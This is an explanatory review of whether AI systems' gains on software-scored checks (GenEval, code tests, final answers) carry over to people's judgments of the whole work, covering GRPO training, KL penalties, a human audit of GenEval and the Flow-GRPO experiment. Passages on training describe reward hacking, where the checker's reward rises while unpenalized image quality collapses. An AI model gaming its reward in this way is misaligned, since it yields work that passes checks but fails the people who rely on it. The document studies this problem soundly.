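# Do gains on automatically checkable skills improve the quality people judge as a whole?

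## Checkable parts, judgments of the whole, and how to measure transfer

Developers often train and compare AI systems on the parts of a task that software can score. A program can count the objects in a generated picture, run tests on a piece of code, or compare a final answer with the known one. People who use the results judge the whole product by a wider standard. A system that improves on the automatic checks may or may not improve by that standard. Researchers have measured both in image generation, programming and mathematics.

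Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, gave image generators a prompt for a cartoon cat dressed as a professor and writing a book with a particular title. Software can look for a cat in the image and read the lettering on the cover, but it can judge much less reliably whether the drawing is attractive or the joke comes across.

A user might report that a calendar program shows meetings an hour late after the clocks change. Software can apply a proposed patch and run the project's tests, including one that fails while the bug is present. The maintainer, who decides which changes enter the project, also wants to know whether the patch fixes the cause, whether it breaks anything the tests don't cover, and whether the next programmer will understand it.

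*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek's report on a model it trained to reason, includes this competition problem: for $a>1$, find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. The answer is $(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$, and a program can check a submitted expression against it. But squaring the equation twice gives a fourth-degree equation, and only one of its four roots solves the original. Someone reading the solution wants to see why the other three fail, yet a solver who picks the right root by luck gets the same score as one who proves it.

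The *checkable component* of these tasks is the object counts, the tests and the final answers. The *checker* is the program that scores them, and it may itself be an AI model, such as an object detector. A *whole-work judgment* is a person's verdict on the complete product by the standard that matters in use, such as preferring one picture to another, merging a patch or accepting a proof. *Transfer* is the extent to which a gain on the checkable component comes with more favorable whole-work judgments.

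A checker and a person can disagree in two ways. A *false pass* is work that the checker accepts and a person rejects, such as the lucky solver's answer. A *false fail* is work that the checker rejects and a person accepts, which may include a patch that fixes the calendar in a way the tests don't account for.

### Measuring transfer

Suppose an older system passes 40% of a benchmark's checks, and people accept 30% of its work. A newer system passes 70%, and people accept 42%. These invented numbers are enough to define the measures.

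The *level gap* is the difference between the checker's score and the human score for one system. Here it grows from 10 points to 28. The *gain gap* is the difference between how much the two scores rise from one system to the next. The checker's score rose by 30 points and the human score by 12, so the gain gap is 18, equal to the growth in the level gap. The human score rose by 0.4 points for each point the checker's score rose.

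On its own, the level gap of 28 points is not evidence for or against transfer, as two more invented cases show.

| Invented case | Checks passed | Work people accept | Level gap | Accepted work per point of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 40% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 10 → 28 | 0.4 |
| People are stricter by a fixed amount | 58% → 88% | 30% → 60% | 28 → 28 | 1.0 |
| People see no improvement | 40% → 70% | 40% → 40% | 0 → 30 | 0 |

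In the second case, the checker scores both systems much higher than people do, but the full gain in its score also appears in people's judgments. In the third, the checker and people gave the older system the same success rate, but the later gain in the checker's score brought no improvement that people could see. Measuring transfer requires both checker scores and human judgments for at least two systems, or for one system at two times.

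A small level gap can also mislead. Work that both the checker and the person accept adds equally to both scores, so the level gap equals the share of false passes minus the share of false fails. A 10-point gap could come from 10% false passes and no false fails, or from 25% false passes and 15% false fails, in which case the checker is wrong about 40% of items. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the two verdicts item by item.

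The figure of 0.4 also depends on the scales used. The same four numbers give a ratio of 0.53 when relative gains are compared, since the checker's score rose by 75% and the acceptance rate by 40%. They give 0.34 when reductions in failures are compared, since failed checks fell by half and rejections by about 17%. Comparison is harder still when the human measure is a five-point rating or a win rate against a rival system, because a point of win rate and a point of acceptance are different quantities. Such ratios can compare results within one study that keeps its scales fixed, but they are a poor basis for ranking image generation against programming.

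### Released systems and training experiments

Much of the evidence on transfer comes from comparing systems that companies have released. For example, people have re-scored GenEval, an image benchmark, and project maintainers have reviewed patches that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. These comparisons show whether a score tracked human judgment across the released systems. They can't show that improving the checkable component caused human judgments to improve, because the systems also differ in many other ways.

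In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare AI-made deliverables with work by human experts. Among the seven models tested, GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, including following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for formatting and layout, and it did best overall. The professionals judged 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the human expert's. But the two models also came from different companies, were trained differently and ran with different tools, so the comparison can't show whether accuracy, the more checkable quality, matters less to professionals than appearance.

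Training experiments remove most of these differences. Researchers train a model with a checker's score as the reward, then compare it with the original. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open language models, reports results for this kind of training as the last stage. The smaller model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 84.3 to 87.6, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.7 to 68.2. Apart from noise in the tests, this stage probably caused both changes.

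Even a before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the reward with the effect of extra practice on the training questions. The cleanest way to separate them is to train two copies of the same starting model on the same questions for the same time, changing only the reward. Researchers usually measure the results of training experiments with more automatic scores, because these cost much less than human judges, but a rise in several automatic scores isn't enough to show transfer in the sense defined here.

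### How training on a checker works

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model by having an automatic checker reward its attempts. The name comes from *Tulu 3*. Earlier practice relied on a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answers people would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function, which in *Tulu 3* gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other.

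RLVR can use different algorithms to turn rewards into changes in the model. A common choice is *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how well an attempt is likely to do. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question.

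During training, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and the checker scores each answer. *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a specified format, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the correct answer. For programming, the checker ran the model's code against prepared test cases.

Each attempt then gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts pass and earn 1 each, while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. The update then makes the passing attempts more probable and the failing ones less so. If only one attempt in 16 passes, its advantage is 3.87, so the update reinforces a rare success much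 more strongly. If all attempts pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the question provides no training signal. The training runs in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) filter out such questions.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the attempts vary little in correctness, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. DeepSeek dropped the division in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and only subtracted the mean.

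With the *KL penalty*, which punishes the model for moving away from its starting version, the quantity that training tries to maximize is

$$
J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]
$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over training questions $q$ and the groups of attempts at them.
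- $G$ is the number of attempts in a group, $o_i$ is the $i$-th attempt, and $A_i$ is its advantage.
- $\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to attempt $o_i$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)$ is the probability under the slightly older version that wrote the attempt. Their ratio, $\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)$, is $\rho_i$.
- $\varepsilon$ sets how far that ratio can usefully move in one update. The clip function holds $\rho_i$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and taking the minimum removes any benefit from going further in the rewarded direction.
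- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the version from which training began. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers the trained model gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically.
- $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

The penalty can be very light. Suppose a model answered a question correctly half the time before training and always does so afterwards, with the relative probabilities of the correct answers unchanged. The divergence is then $\log 2$, or about 0.69. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives the simplest version of the objective as expected reward minus the weighted divergence. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty would be about 0.0007, while the reward would rise by 0.5. *DeepSeek-R1* used that coefficient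 and also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, which let the model drift further. *DeepSeekMath* had used 0.04. By late 2025 DeepSeek was varying the penalty's strength by subject, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* notes that a weak penalty or none at all can work better for mathematics.

This matters for transfer because the checker gives every passing attempt the same reward, so a clear proof earns no more than a baffling one with the same final answer. The KL penalty doesn't favor clarity either, but it does keep the model near its earlier habits. Without it, training can more easily lead to *reward hacking*, in which the reward rises without the improvement it was meant to track. In the experiments of *Tulu 3*, weaker penalties let the model move further from its starting point, and its average score across all tests typically fell as it did. Formal models of partial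 scoring address when this kind of optimization helps, does nothing or harms.

All of this applies beyond text. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) applied the same group-relative method to an image generator, rewarding it for correct object counts, colors and positions.

### Human judgment is a noisy standard

The human judgments in this comparison need as much care as the checker. In the preprint *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024), Wiles and colleagues tested how much such judgments depend on how the question is asked. They generated images from about 2,000 prompts with four models and had people judge them under four annotation templates. The first asked "How consistent is the image with the prompt?" on a scale from 1 to 5. The second had raters mark whether each word of the prompt matched the image. The third asked a list of questions generated from the prompt, such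 as "Is there a cat?", and the fourth showed two images side by side and asked which matched the prompt better. They report that 40 raters gave about 108,000 answers over 2,675 hours.

On the half of the prompts that came from existing datasets, which model ranked higher depended on the template. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model in the group, scored significantly higher than Google's Imagen on the five-point scale and the word-by-word marking, while Imagen came out ahead on the question list and the side-by-side comparison. On the other half, which the researchers constructed skill by skill, Imagen ranked higher on all four templates. Across model pairs, the three templates that rate one image at a time predicted the side-by-side choice for a given prompt only about 70% of the time.

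These templates all asked only whether the image fits the prompt, but raters still applied other standards. One marked down a picture that fitted its prompt, a giraffe standing in a field, and the researchers suspect this was because the picture was grey. Three raters gave the same imperfect picture of a raccoon holding a cat scores of 2, 3 and 4. Disagreement was worst on long prompts and on prompts that require particular knowledge, such as what a bottle of Irn-Bru looks like. Dropping the contentious prompts reduced the conflict between templates, but left fewer and perhaps easier cases for testing the models. Judging a whole work is broader than answering any of these questions, and there's little reason to expect those judgments to be more consistent.

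Expert raters also disagree with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals grade deliverables from their own occupations. These graders spent over an hour per comparison on average and agreed with one another 71% of the time. In *GENFIG1* (2026), nine published researchers ranked candidate figures for scientific papers. Their rankings correlated only moderately (0.50 on Kendall's tau, where 1 is identical order and 0 is no relation), partly because some cared more about visual design and others about how much information the figure contained.

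People's expectations also affect how they judge a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people worked with a language model after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its abilities. Those who read the overstated description started with a higher opinion of the model, and using it for three tasks narrowed the difference but didn't eliminate it. The quality of what participants produced depended only on the model itself. Studies in which raters know or can guess which system they are judging therefore deserve some suspicion.

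Some of this noise averages out. In *PixelBench* (2026), ten people ranked pixel art by twelve systems. When the raters were split into groups of two and eight, the two groups' leaderboards nearly always correlated at 0.93 or more. Adding raters does not correct a bias they all share or a badly chosen question, so a leaderboard can be stable and still measure the wrong thing.

Random rater error makes transfer look smaller than it is. Suppose each rater gives the wrong verdict 15% of the time, whatever the quality of the work. Two such raters would agree on about 75% of items, not far from the professionals' 71%. In the invented example, the true rise of 12 points in accepted work would then be measured as 8.4 points, and the ratio as 0.28 instead of 0.4. Small samples add uncertainty. With 100 pieces of work from each system and no rater error, the 95% interval around the 12-point rise runs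 from about −1 to 25 points, which is compatible with no transfer and with a ratio above 0.8.

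## An image benchmark re-scored by people: GenEval

GenEval tests whether an image generator puts the right objects into a picture, in the right number, colors and positions. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) proposed it in *GenEval* as a cheaper alternative to human raters. Developers have since reported GenEval scores for many well-known image models, and some use its checker as a training reward. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked people to score the images that eight models made for the same prompts. Their audit lets us compare the gains the checker measured with the gains people saw.

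### How GenEval scores an image

GenEval has 553 prompts in six categories. Each category has a template, which a program fills in with objects, numbers, colors and positions.

| Category | Prompts | Example | What the picture must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a dining table | The object |
| Two objects | 99 | a baseball bat and a bear | Both objects |
| Counting | 80 | two backpacks | Exactly that number, from 2 to 4 |
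| Color | 94 | a blue cow | The object in that color |
| Position | 100 | a dog right of a teddy bear | Both objects in that arrangement |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a green bus and a purple microwave | Both objects, each in its own color |

The checker starts with an object detector, Mask2Former, trained on COCO, a set of labeled photographs covering 80 kinds of everyday object. The detector draws a box and an outline around each object it recognizes and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. GenEval accepts detections that score above 0.3, but raises the threshold to 0.9 for counting because the detector tends to detect too many copies when an image contains several similar objects.

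To check a color, the program crops the picture to the object's box, paints the background grey, and passes the crop to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP picks the best-fitting caption from a list such as "a photo of a red cow" and "a photo of a blue cow". To check a position, the program compares the centers of the two boxes, which must be a minimum distance apart that scales with the size of the boxes. A picture scores 1 if everything is right and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the average of the six category averages.

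A program that compares bounding boxes can fail a correct picture, as in Kamath and colleagues' example of a suitcase under a table. The table's box includes its legs and reaches the floor, so a suitcase standing between the legs lies inside that box. Suppose the table's box is 400 pixels high and the suitcase's is 280, and both start at the floor. Their centers are 200 and 140 pixels above the floor, only 60 apart. If the minimum distance between centers is a tenth of the boxes' combined height, or 68 pixels, the program finds the suitcase neither above nor below the table and fails the picture.

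Ghosh and colleagues measured how often the checker made mistakes. They had five people annotate each of 1,200 images, a third of them real photographs and the rest from two generators of the time, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL. The checker agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, the checker matched them 91% of the time. CLIPScore, an older measure of how well a picture matches its prompt overall, agreed with the annotators 80% of the time on the full set, but GenEval's agreement was 22 points higher than CLIPScore's on counting.

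### The audit

Kamath and colleagues took one image per prompt from each of eight models released between 2022 and 2025. For six of the models, they added a second set made with *prompt rewriting*, in which a language model expands the short prompt into a detailed description. Three people judged each image, for a total of 23,226 annotations. All three agreed on 85.1% of the images, and the majority decided the rest.

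| Model | Checker | People | Level gap | Checker, with rewriting | People, with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 2.3 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | −3.1 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | −5.4 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | −7.4 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | −10.2 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
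| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | −8.9 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | −11.0 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | −17.7 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

From Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the checker's score rose by 30.6 points and the human score by 50.6. The gain gap is −20 points, and the human score rose about 1.65 points for each point on the checker. Anyone relying on the published scores would have underestimated how much image generators had improved at this task.

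Checker scores of 75 or 80 also made the models seem to have much more room for improvement than they did. People accepted about 95% of the rewritten-prompt images from each of Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini. With 553 images per model, differences of less than about 2.6 points at that level could easily be chance, so the four models are effectively tied on the human scores. The checker's scores for the same models spanned 7.6 points, with Gemini third. Papers often report gains of 2 or 3 points on GenEval as progress.

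The checker and human raters could rank two models in opposite orders. Without rewriting, Gemini scored 3.4 points lower than Bagel on the checker but 5.4 points higher with human raters.

If both scores are treated as shares of the same images, the checker rejected 24.6% of Gemini's pictures and people rejected 6.9%. At least 17.7% of the pictures must then be false fails, which the checker rejected but people accepted. That is at least seven in ten of the checker's rejections.

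Some developers still use GenEval as a headline result. *RAISE* (2026), which describes a method for refining pictures without further training, reports a score of 0.94. That is higher than any model's automatic score in the audit, including models whose pictures people almost always accepted. *RAISE* uses vision tools to verify its pictures during refinement, so part of its advantage may come from favoring pictures that a detector can easily interpret.

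The human scores measure only whether a picture matched its prompt. Raters also judged whether its objects were well formed, but Kamath and colleagues asked this only to help raters keep the two questions apart, and they didn't analyze the answers. In their instructions, a picture of two dogs counts as a match even though one dog has two faces. The audit therefore compares machine and human judgments of prompt-matching, and it can't show whether people found Gemini's pictures better overall.

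### Did the checker get worse?

Kamath and colleagues call the growing mismatch *benchmark drift* and attribute it to a change in the generated images. The detector was trained on COCO photographs, which usually show dining tables from above with chairs or people around them. It recognized a table drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labeled one drawn by Bagel as a bench. When Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labeled the toothbrush as a bird, perhaps because objects above buses in COCO are more often birds.

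These are real failures, but the level gap would have grown even if the checker's error rates had stayed the same. Suppose the checker wrongly fails a share $a$ of the pictures that people accept and wrongly passes a share $b$ of those they reject. If people accept a share $h$ of all pictures, the checker's score is

$$
s=(1-a)\,h+b\,(1-h)=b+(1-a-b)\,h .
$$

With $a$ at about 20% and $b$ at about 19%, this formula gives the checker's scores for both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Gemini. Those rates are close to the 17% disagreement that Ghosh and colleagues found when GenEval was released. When people reject about half the pictures, false passes and false fails nearly cancel, so the checker's average score looks accurate. When people accept almost every picture, the checker can wrongly pass only a few, and false fails pull its score down. The checker's errors also multiply every gain by $1-a-b$,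 here about 0.6, so gains look smaller, as they do when human raters make random errors.

Fixed error rates don't explain all the results. They predict checker scores of 75.0 for Qwen-Image and 72.1 for Bagel, but the actual scores were 81.4 and 78.8. The checker's errors therefore depend on which model made the images, which is why it ranked Gemini below both. The audit reports only the net difference for each model, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar images and how much from constant errors that no longer cancel out.

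The starting point is also uncertain. In the audit, people gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a slightly lower score than the checker did. In the original study, people gave it 57 and the checker gave it 50, while IF-XL got 72 from people and 61 from the checker. The two studies asked different raters different questions, so the audit's figures are best compared with one another rather than with the original study's.

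### GenEval 2 and the arithmetic of combining parts

Kamath and colleagues built a harder test, GenEval 2, with 800 prompts. They measure a prompt's difficulty by its number of *atoms*, where each object, attribute, count or relation is one atom. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms, and "Seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten. The test has 100 prompts at each length from 3 to 10 atoms. Half the objects come from outside COCO, and counts go up to seven.

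For half of the prompts, raters checked each atom separately, and a picture counted as correct only if every atom was right. Qwen-Image with rewriting did best, getting 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

Most of that fall follows from multiplication. If each atom is right with probability 0.853, independently of the others, a prompt with $k$ atoms is right with probability $0.853^k$. That is 62% for 3 atoms and 20% for 10. Averaged over the eight lengths, which are equally common, it comes to

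$$
\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=3}^{10}0.853^{k}\approx 0.38 ,
$$

only about two points above the observed figure. A model needs no special weakness at combining things to go from 85% to 36%.

The calculation assumes that all atoms are equally hard, that errors are independent, and that an atom is no harder in a long prompt than in a short one. The first assumption is clearly false. Gemini drew 99% of objects correctly but only about 70% of counts and positions. Its results by prompt length, without rewriting, also cast doubt on the third. Gemini got 84.4% of atoms right overall, which gives these predictions:

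| Atoms in prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted % correct | 60 | 51 | 43 | 36 | 31 | 26 | 22 | 18 |
| Observed % correct | 58 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 18 | 20 | 12 | 4 |

The prediction works well up to six atoms and is too high after that. At ten atoms it is 18%, but only 4% of pictures succeeded, or two out of about 50. A true rate of 18% would be unlikely to produce so few successes, even in a sample this small. Gemini probably draws each atom less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. Errors clustering in the same pictures would not explain the shortfall, because that would make whole prompts succeed more often than predicted.

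Multiplication also means that equal gains on the parts can bring very unequal gains on the whole. From Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Stable Diffusion XL, human-judged accuracy rose by 11.6 points on atoms but only 1.8 on whole prompts. From Bagel to Qwen-Image, it rose by 10.3 points on atoms and 10.8 on whole prompts. When a task needs every part to be right, gains on the parts may barely improve the whole until the parts are already fairly accurate.

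### Scoring atoms with Soft-TIFA

For GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues replaced the detector with a visual question-answering model, which answers questions about a picture. Two existing methods already used such models. VQAScore asks whether the image shows what the prompt describes and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. TIFA has a language model break the prompt into several questions, and the score is the share answered correctly.

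The new method, Soft-TIFA, uses templates to write one question per atom, so no part of the prompt goes unchecked. It records the probability $p_i$ that the model gives to the right answer for atom $i$, and then combines the $N$ probabilities in one of two ways:

$$
\text{Soft-TIFA}_{\text{AM}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i
\qquad\qquad
\text{Soft-TIFA}_{\text{GM}}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\Big)^{1/N}
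$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates what share of the atoms are right. The geometric mean (GM) falls close to zero if any atom is clearly wrong, so it better reflects whether the image satisfies the whole prompt. When prompted for four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows, Flux.1-dev got both counts wrong and the other five atoms right. The image had an AM of 0.71 and a GM of 0.01.

Kamath and colleagues compared the methods by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen correct picture above a randomly chosen incorrect one. With Qwen3-VL answering the questions, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA reached 94.5%, against 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. But with GPT-4o, VQAScore was slightly ahead of Soft-TIFA, at 91.2% to 90.6%. Soft-TIFA was still weak on relations such as "chasing". Its scores for Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini averaged 31.4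 on these atoms, compared with 65.0 from people.

The geometric version of Soft-TIFA sorts pictures well, but it overstates progress on its own test, whereas the original GenEval understated it. The geometric mean is higher than the probability that all atoms are right, which is the product without the $N$-th root, so the method scored all eight models above the human rate for whole prompts. From Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Gemini, its score rose by 39.4 points, from 5.2 to 44.6, while the human rate rose by 28.5, from 2.5 to 31.0.

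To study drift, Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore and Soft-TIFA with three versions of the Qwen question-answering model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. VQAScore agreed well with people on image models older than the question-answering model, and less well on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less. This drop in agreement is better evidence of drift than the level gap, because a higher share of correct pictures doesn't by itself change AUROC. Kamath and colleagues suggest that Soft-TIFA drifts less because its questions are narrow. A model that handles a new style of picture poorly as a whole may still correctly answer whether the cows are plastic. They also warn that Soft-TIFA could drift in the same way over a longer period.

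### How benchmark rankings compare with people's preferences

Preference leaderboards come closer to a judgment of the whole picture. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes how LMArena users compare pictures from different models for the same prompt, without knowing which model made which. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) points out that these rankings have their own bias because they depend on which prompts users submit.

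*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open image model, compares the LMArena ratings of six recent models with their scores on GenEval and on DPG-Bench, which uses long prompts with many objects and details. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had the highest preference rating but ranked in the middle on both benchmarks. The Boogu-Image developers also say that one version of their model scored 0.92 on GenEval, while the stronger version they released scored 0.85.

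Six models is a small sample, and developers have a reason to discount tests on which their model does not lead. In the same report's longer tables, GPT-Image-2 is second of 14 models on GenEval but 13th of 17 on DPG-Bench. HiDream-O1-Image leads both tables, but voters in a blind comparison preferred two Boogu models that scored 0.06 lower on GenEval. The developers ran that comparison themselves, although its ranking of models matched LMArena's.

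A smaller, independent check comes from K-Sort Arena's September 2025 leaderboard, which *K-Sort Eval* (2026) reproduces. Stable Diffusion 3.5 large and Flux.1-dev were almost tied there, at 28.97 and 28.83. GenEval's checker had put them 6.7 points apart in the audit without rewriting, and the audit's raters had put them 3.9 points apart.

One reason for such mismatches is that the benchmark scores now vary little. All 17 models in the DPG-Bench table fall within six points. Another is that people's preferences also depend on qualities these benchmarks don't score. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, argue that leading models have largely mastered basic prompt-following and now differ more in realism and creativity. They had 80 annotators from art academies label pictures and trained a judge model on the labels. In the *Boogu-Image-0.1* report's results on that benchmark,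 scores for Chinese prompts span about 31 points for creativity and 18 for prompt alignment. GPT-Image-2 ranks first overall, as it does among voters.

Automatic checks can still rank models well on how closely their pictures match the prompt. In *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts compared pairs of pictures from 16 models and judged alignment with the prompt separately from beauty. A model ranking based on a checklist of yes-or-no questions correlated at 0.87 with the experts' alignment ranking. The checklist was much less reliable on individual pairs with a clear winner, with an AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Liang and colleagues note that a picture can satisfy every item and still look unnatural or make no sense as a whole. The model that follows prompts best does not always make the best-looking pictures. Among the 12 models in *DynT2I-Eval* (2026), FLUX.2-klein-9B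 ranked first for alignment and Z-Image-Turbo ranked first for perceptual quality.

Harder checkable tests seem to track preference better. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) has 801 prompts with strict requirements, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. Its scoring program marks each object on the picture before counting, and its verdicts matched people's on 95.3% of 365 questions. The benchmark's scores correlated strongly with three preference leaderboards. This fits the view that GenEval scores stopped tracking preference partly because the test became too easy, although generally better models would tend to do well on both GenOlympiad and the leaderboards.

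There were exceptions even here. Nano Banana Pro, a successor to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, had the highest *GenOlympiad* score of any image generator, meeting every requirement on 23.9% of tasks, but ranked only in the middle of the three leaderboards. GPT-6 Astra, which drew its pictures by writing code for a web page, met every requirement on 40.5% of tasks. But GPT-4.1, which rated the pictures' appearance in place of people, gave Astra's pictures an average of 4.61 out of 10, compared with 5.51 for those of GPT-Image-2.5, which met every requirement on only 14.9% of tasks.

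## Training an image model on GenEval's checker

The audit compared released models, whereas Liu and colleagues trained one in *Flow-GRPO*, published in May 2025. They used GenEval's checker as the reward for the open image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The model's GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, above the 0.84 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained it with and without a KL penalty, and the two runs reached the same GenEval score but produced very different pictures.

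### The reward and the training prompts

GenEval gives each picture a score of 1 or 0. For training, Liu and colleagues used a graded reward. On counting prompts it is

$$
r = 1-\frac{|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}},
$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of objects the prompt asks for and $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number the detector finds. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, a picture with four earns 1, a picture with three or five earns 0.75, and a picture with two earns 0.5.

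Partial credit matters because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts, here 24 pictures per prompt. Suppose half the pictures show three giraffes and half show two. With a reward of 1 or 0, all 24 would get 0, and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. With the graded reward, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.125. The model can then move toward the right number before it has ever drawn it, because pictures with three giraffes get an advantage of +1 and those with two get −1.

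On color and position prompts, a picture gets part of the reward for showing the right number of objects and the rest if the color or position is also right. For "a laptop below a sports ball", a picture with the two side by side gets only the first part.

Liu and colleagues weighted the prompts toward the original model's weaknesses. Of every 17 prompts, 7 were about position and 5 about counting. None asked for only a single object, which the model could already draw.

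| GenEval category | Share of training prompts | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 41% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 29% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Attribute binding | 18% | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Color | 6% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Two objects | 6% | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Single object | 0% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Position and counting together account for 64% of the rise in the overall score.

The training prompts came from GenEval's scripts. Liu and colleagues removed every test prompt from the training set, including versions that only swapped the order of the objects. The model therefore couldn't memorize the test, but it trained on the same templates and the same 80 kinds of object, with the same checker. Its score of 0.95 shows that it can handle new combinations of the objects and templates it had trained on.

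Stable Diffusion 3.5 turns random noise into a picture through a series of steps with no further randomness. GRPO needs varied attempts and a probability for each step, so Liu and colleagues added a little noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of pictures the same.

Training used 10 steps per picture instead of the usual 40, which made it more than four times as fast. The 10-step pictures were blurry and had shifted colors, but the checker could still identify which ones fitted the prompt better.

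### The same score with and without a KL penalty

For this kind of model, the KL penalty has a simple form. At each step, it compares the partly finished picture that the trained model would produce on average, $\bar{x}_\theta$, with the one the original model would produce, $\bar{x}_{\text{ref}}$:

$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_\theta-\bar{x}_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}.
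$$

Here $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of added noise and $\Delta t$ is the step size. The distance covers the whole picture, so the penalty discourages changes to the lighting and background as well as to the objects. Liu and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.04.

They then measured picture quality with five automatic scores on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to GenEval's templates.

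| Measure | What it scores | Original model | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Objects, counts, colors, positions | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeQA | Distortion and damaged texture | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Aesthetic Score | Visual appeal | 5.39 | 4.93 | 5.25 |
| ImageReward | Predicted human preference | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| PickScore | Predicted human preference | 22.34 | 21.16 | 22.37 |
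| UnifiedReward | Predicted human preference | 3.33 | 2.94 | 3.51 |

Without the penalty, all five quality scores fell. With it, DeQA and the Aesthetic Score fell slightly, while the three preference scores rose or held steady. ImageReward and PickScore partly measure how well a picture fits its prompt, so better prompt-following may explain some of the improvement.

The penalty slowed training, but Liu and colleagues found that the penalized model eventually reached the same reward with its picture quality largely intact. This showed that the penalty did more than stop the model early.

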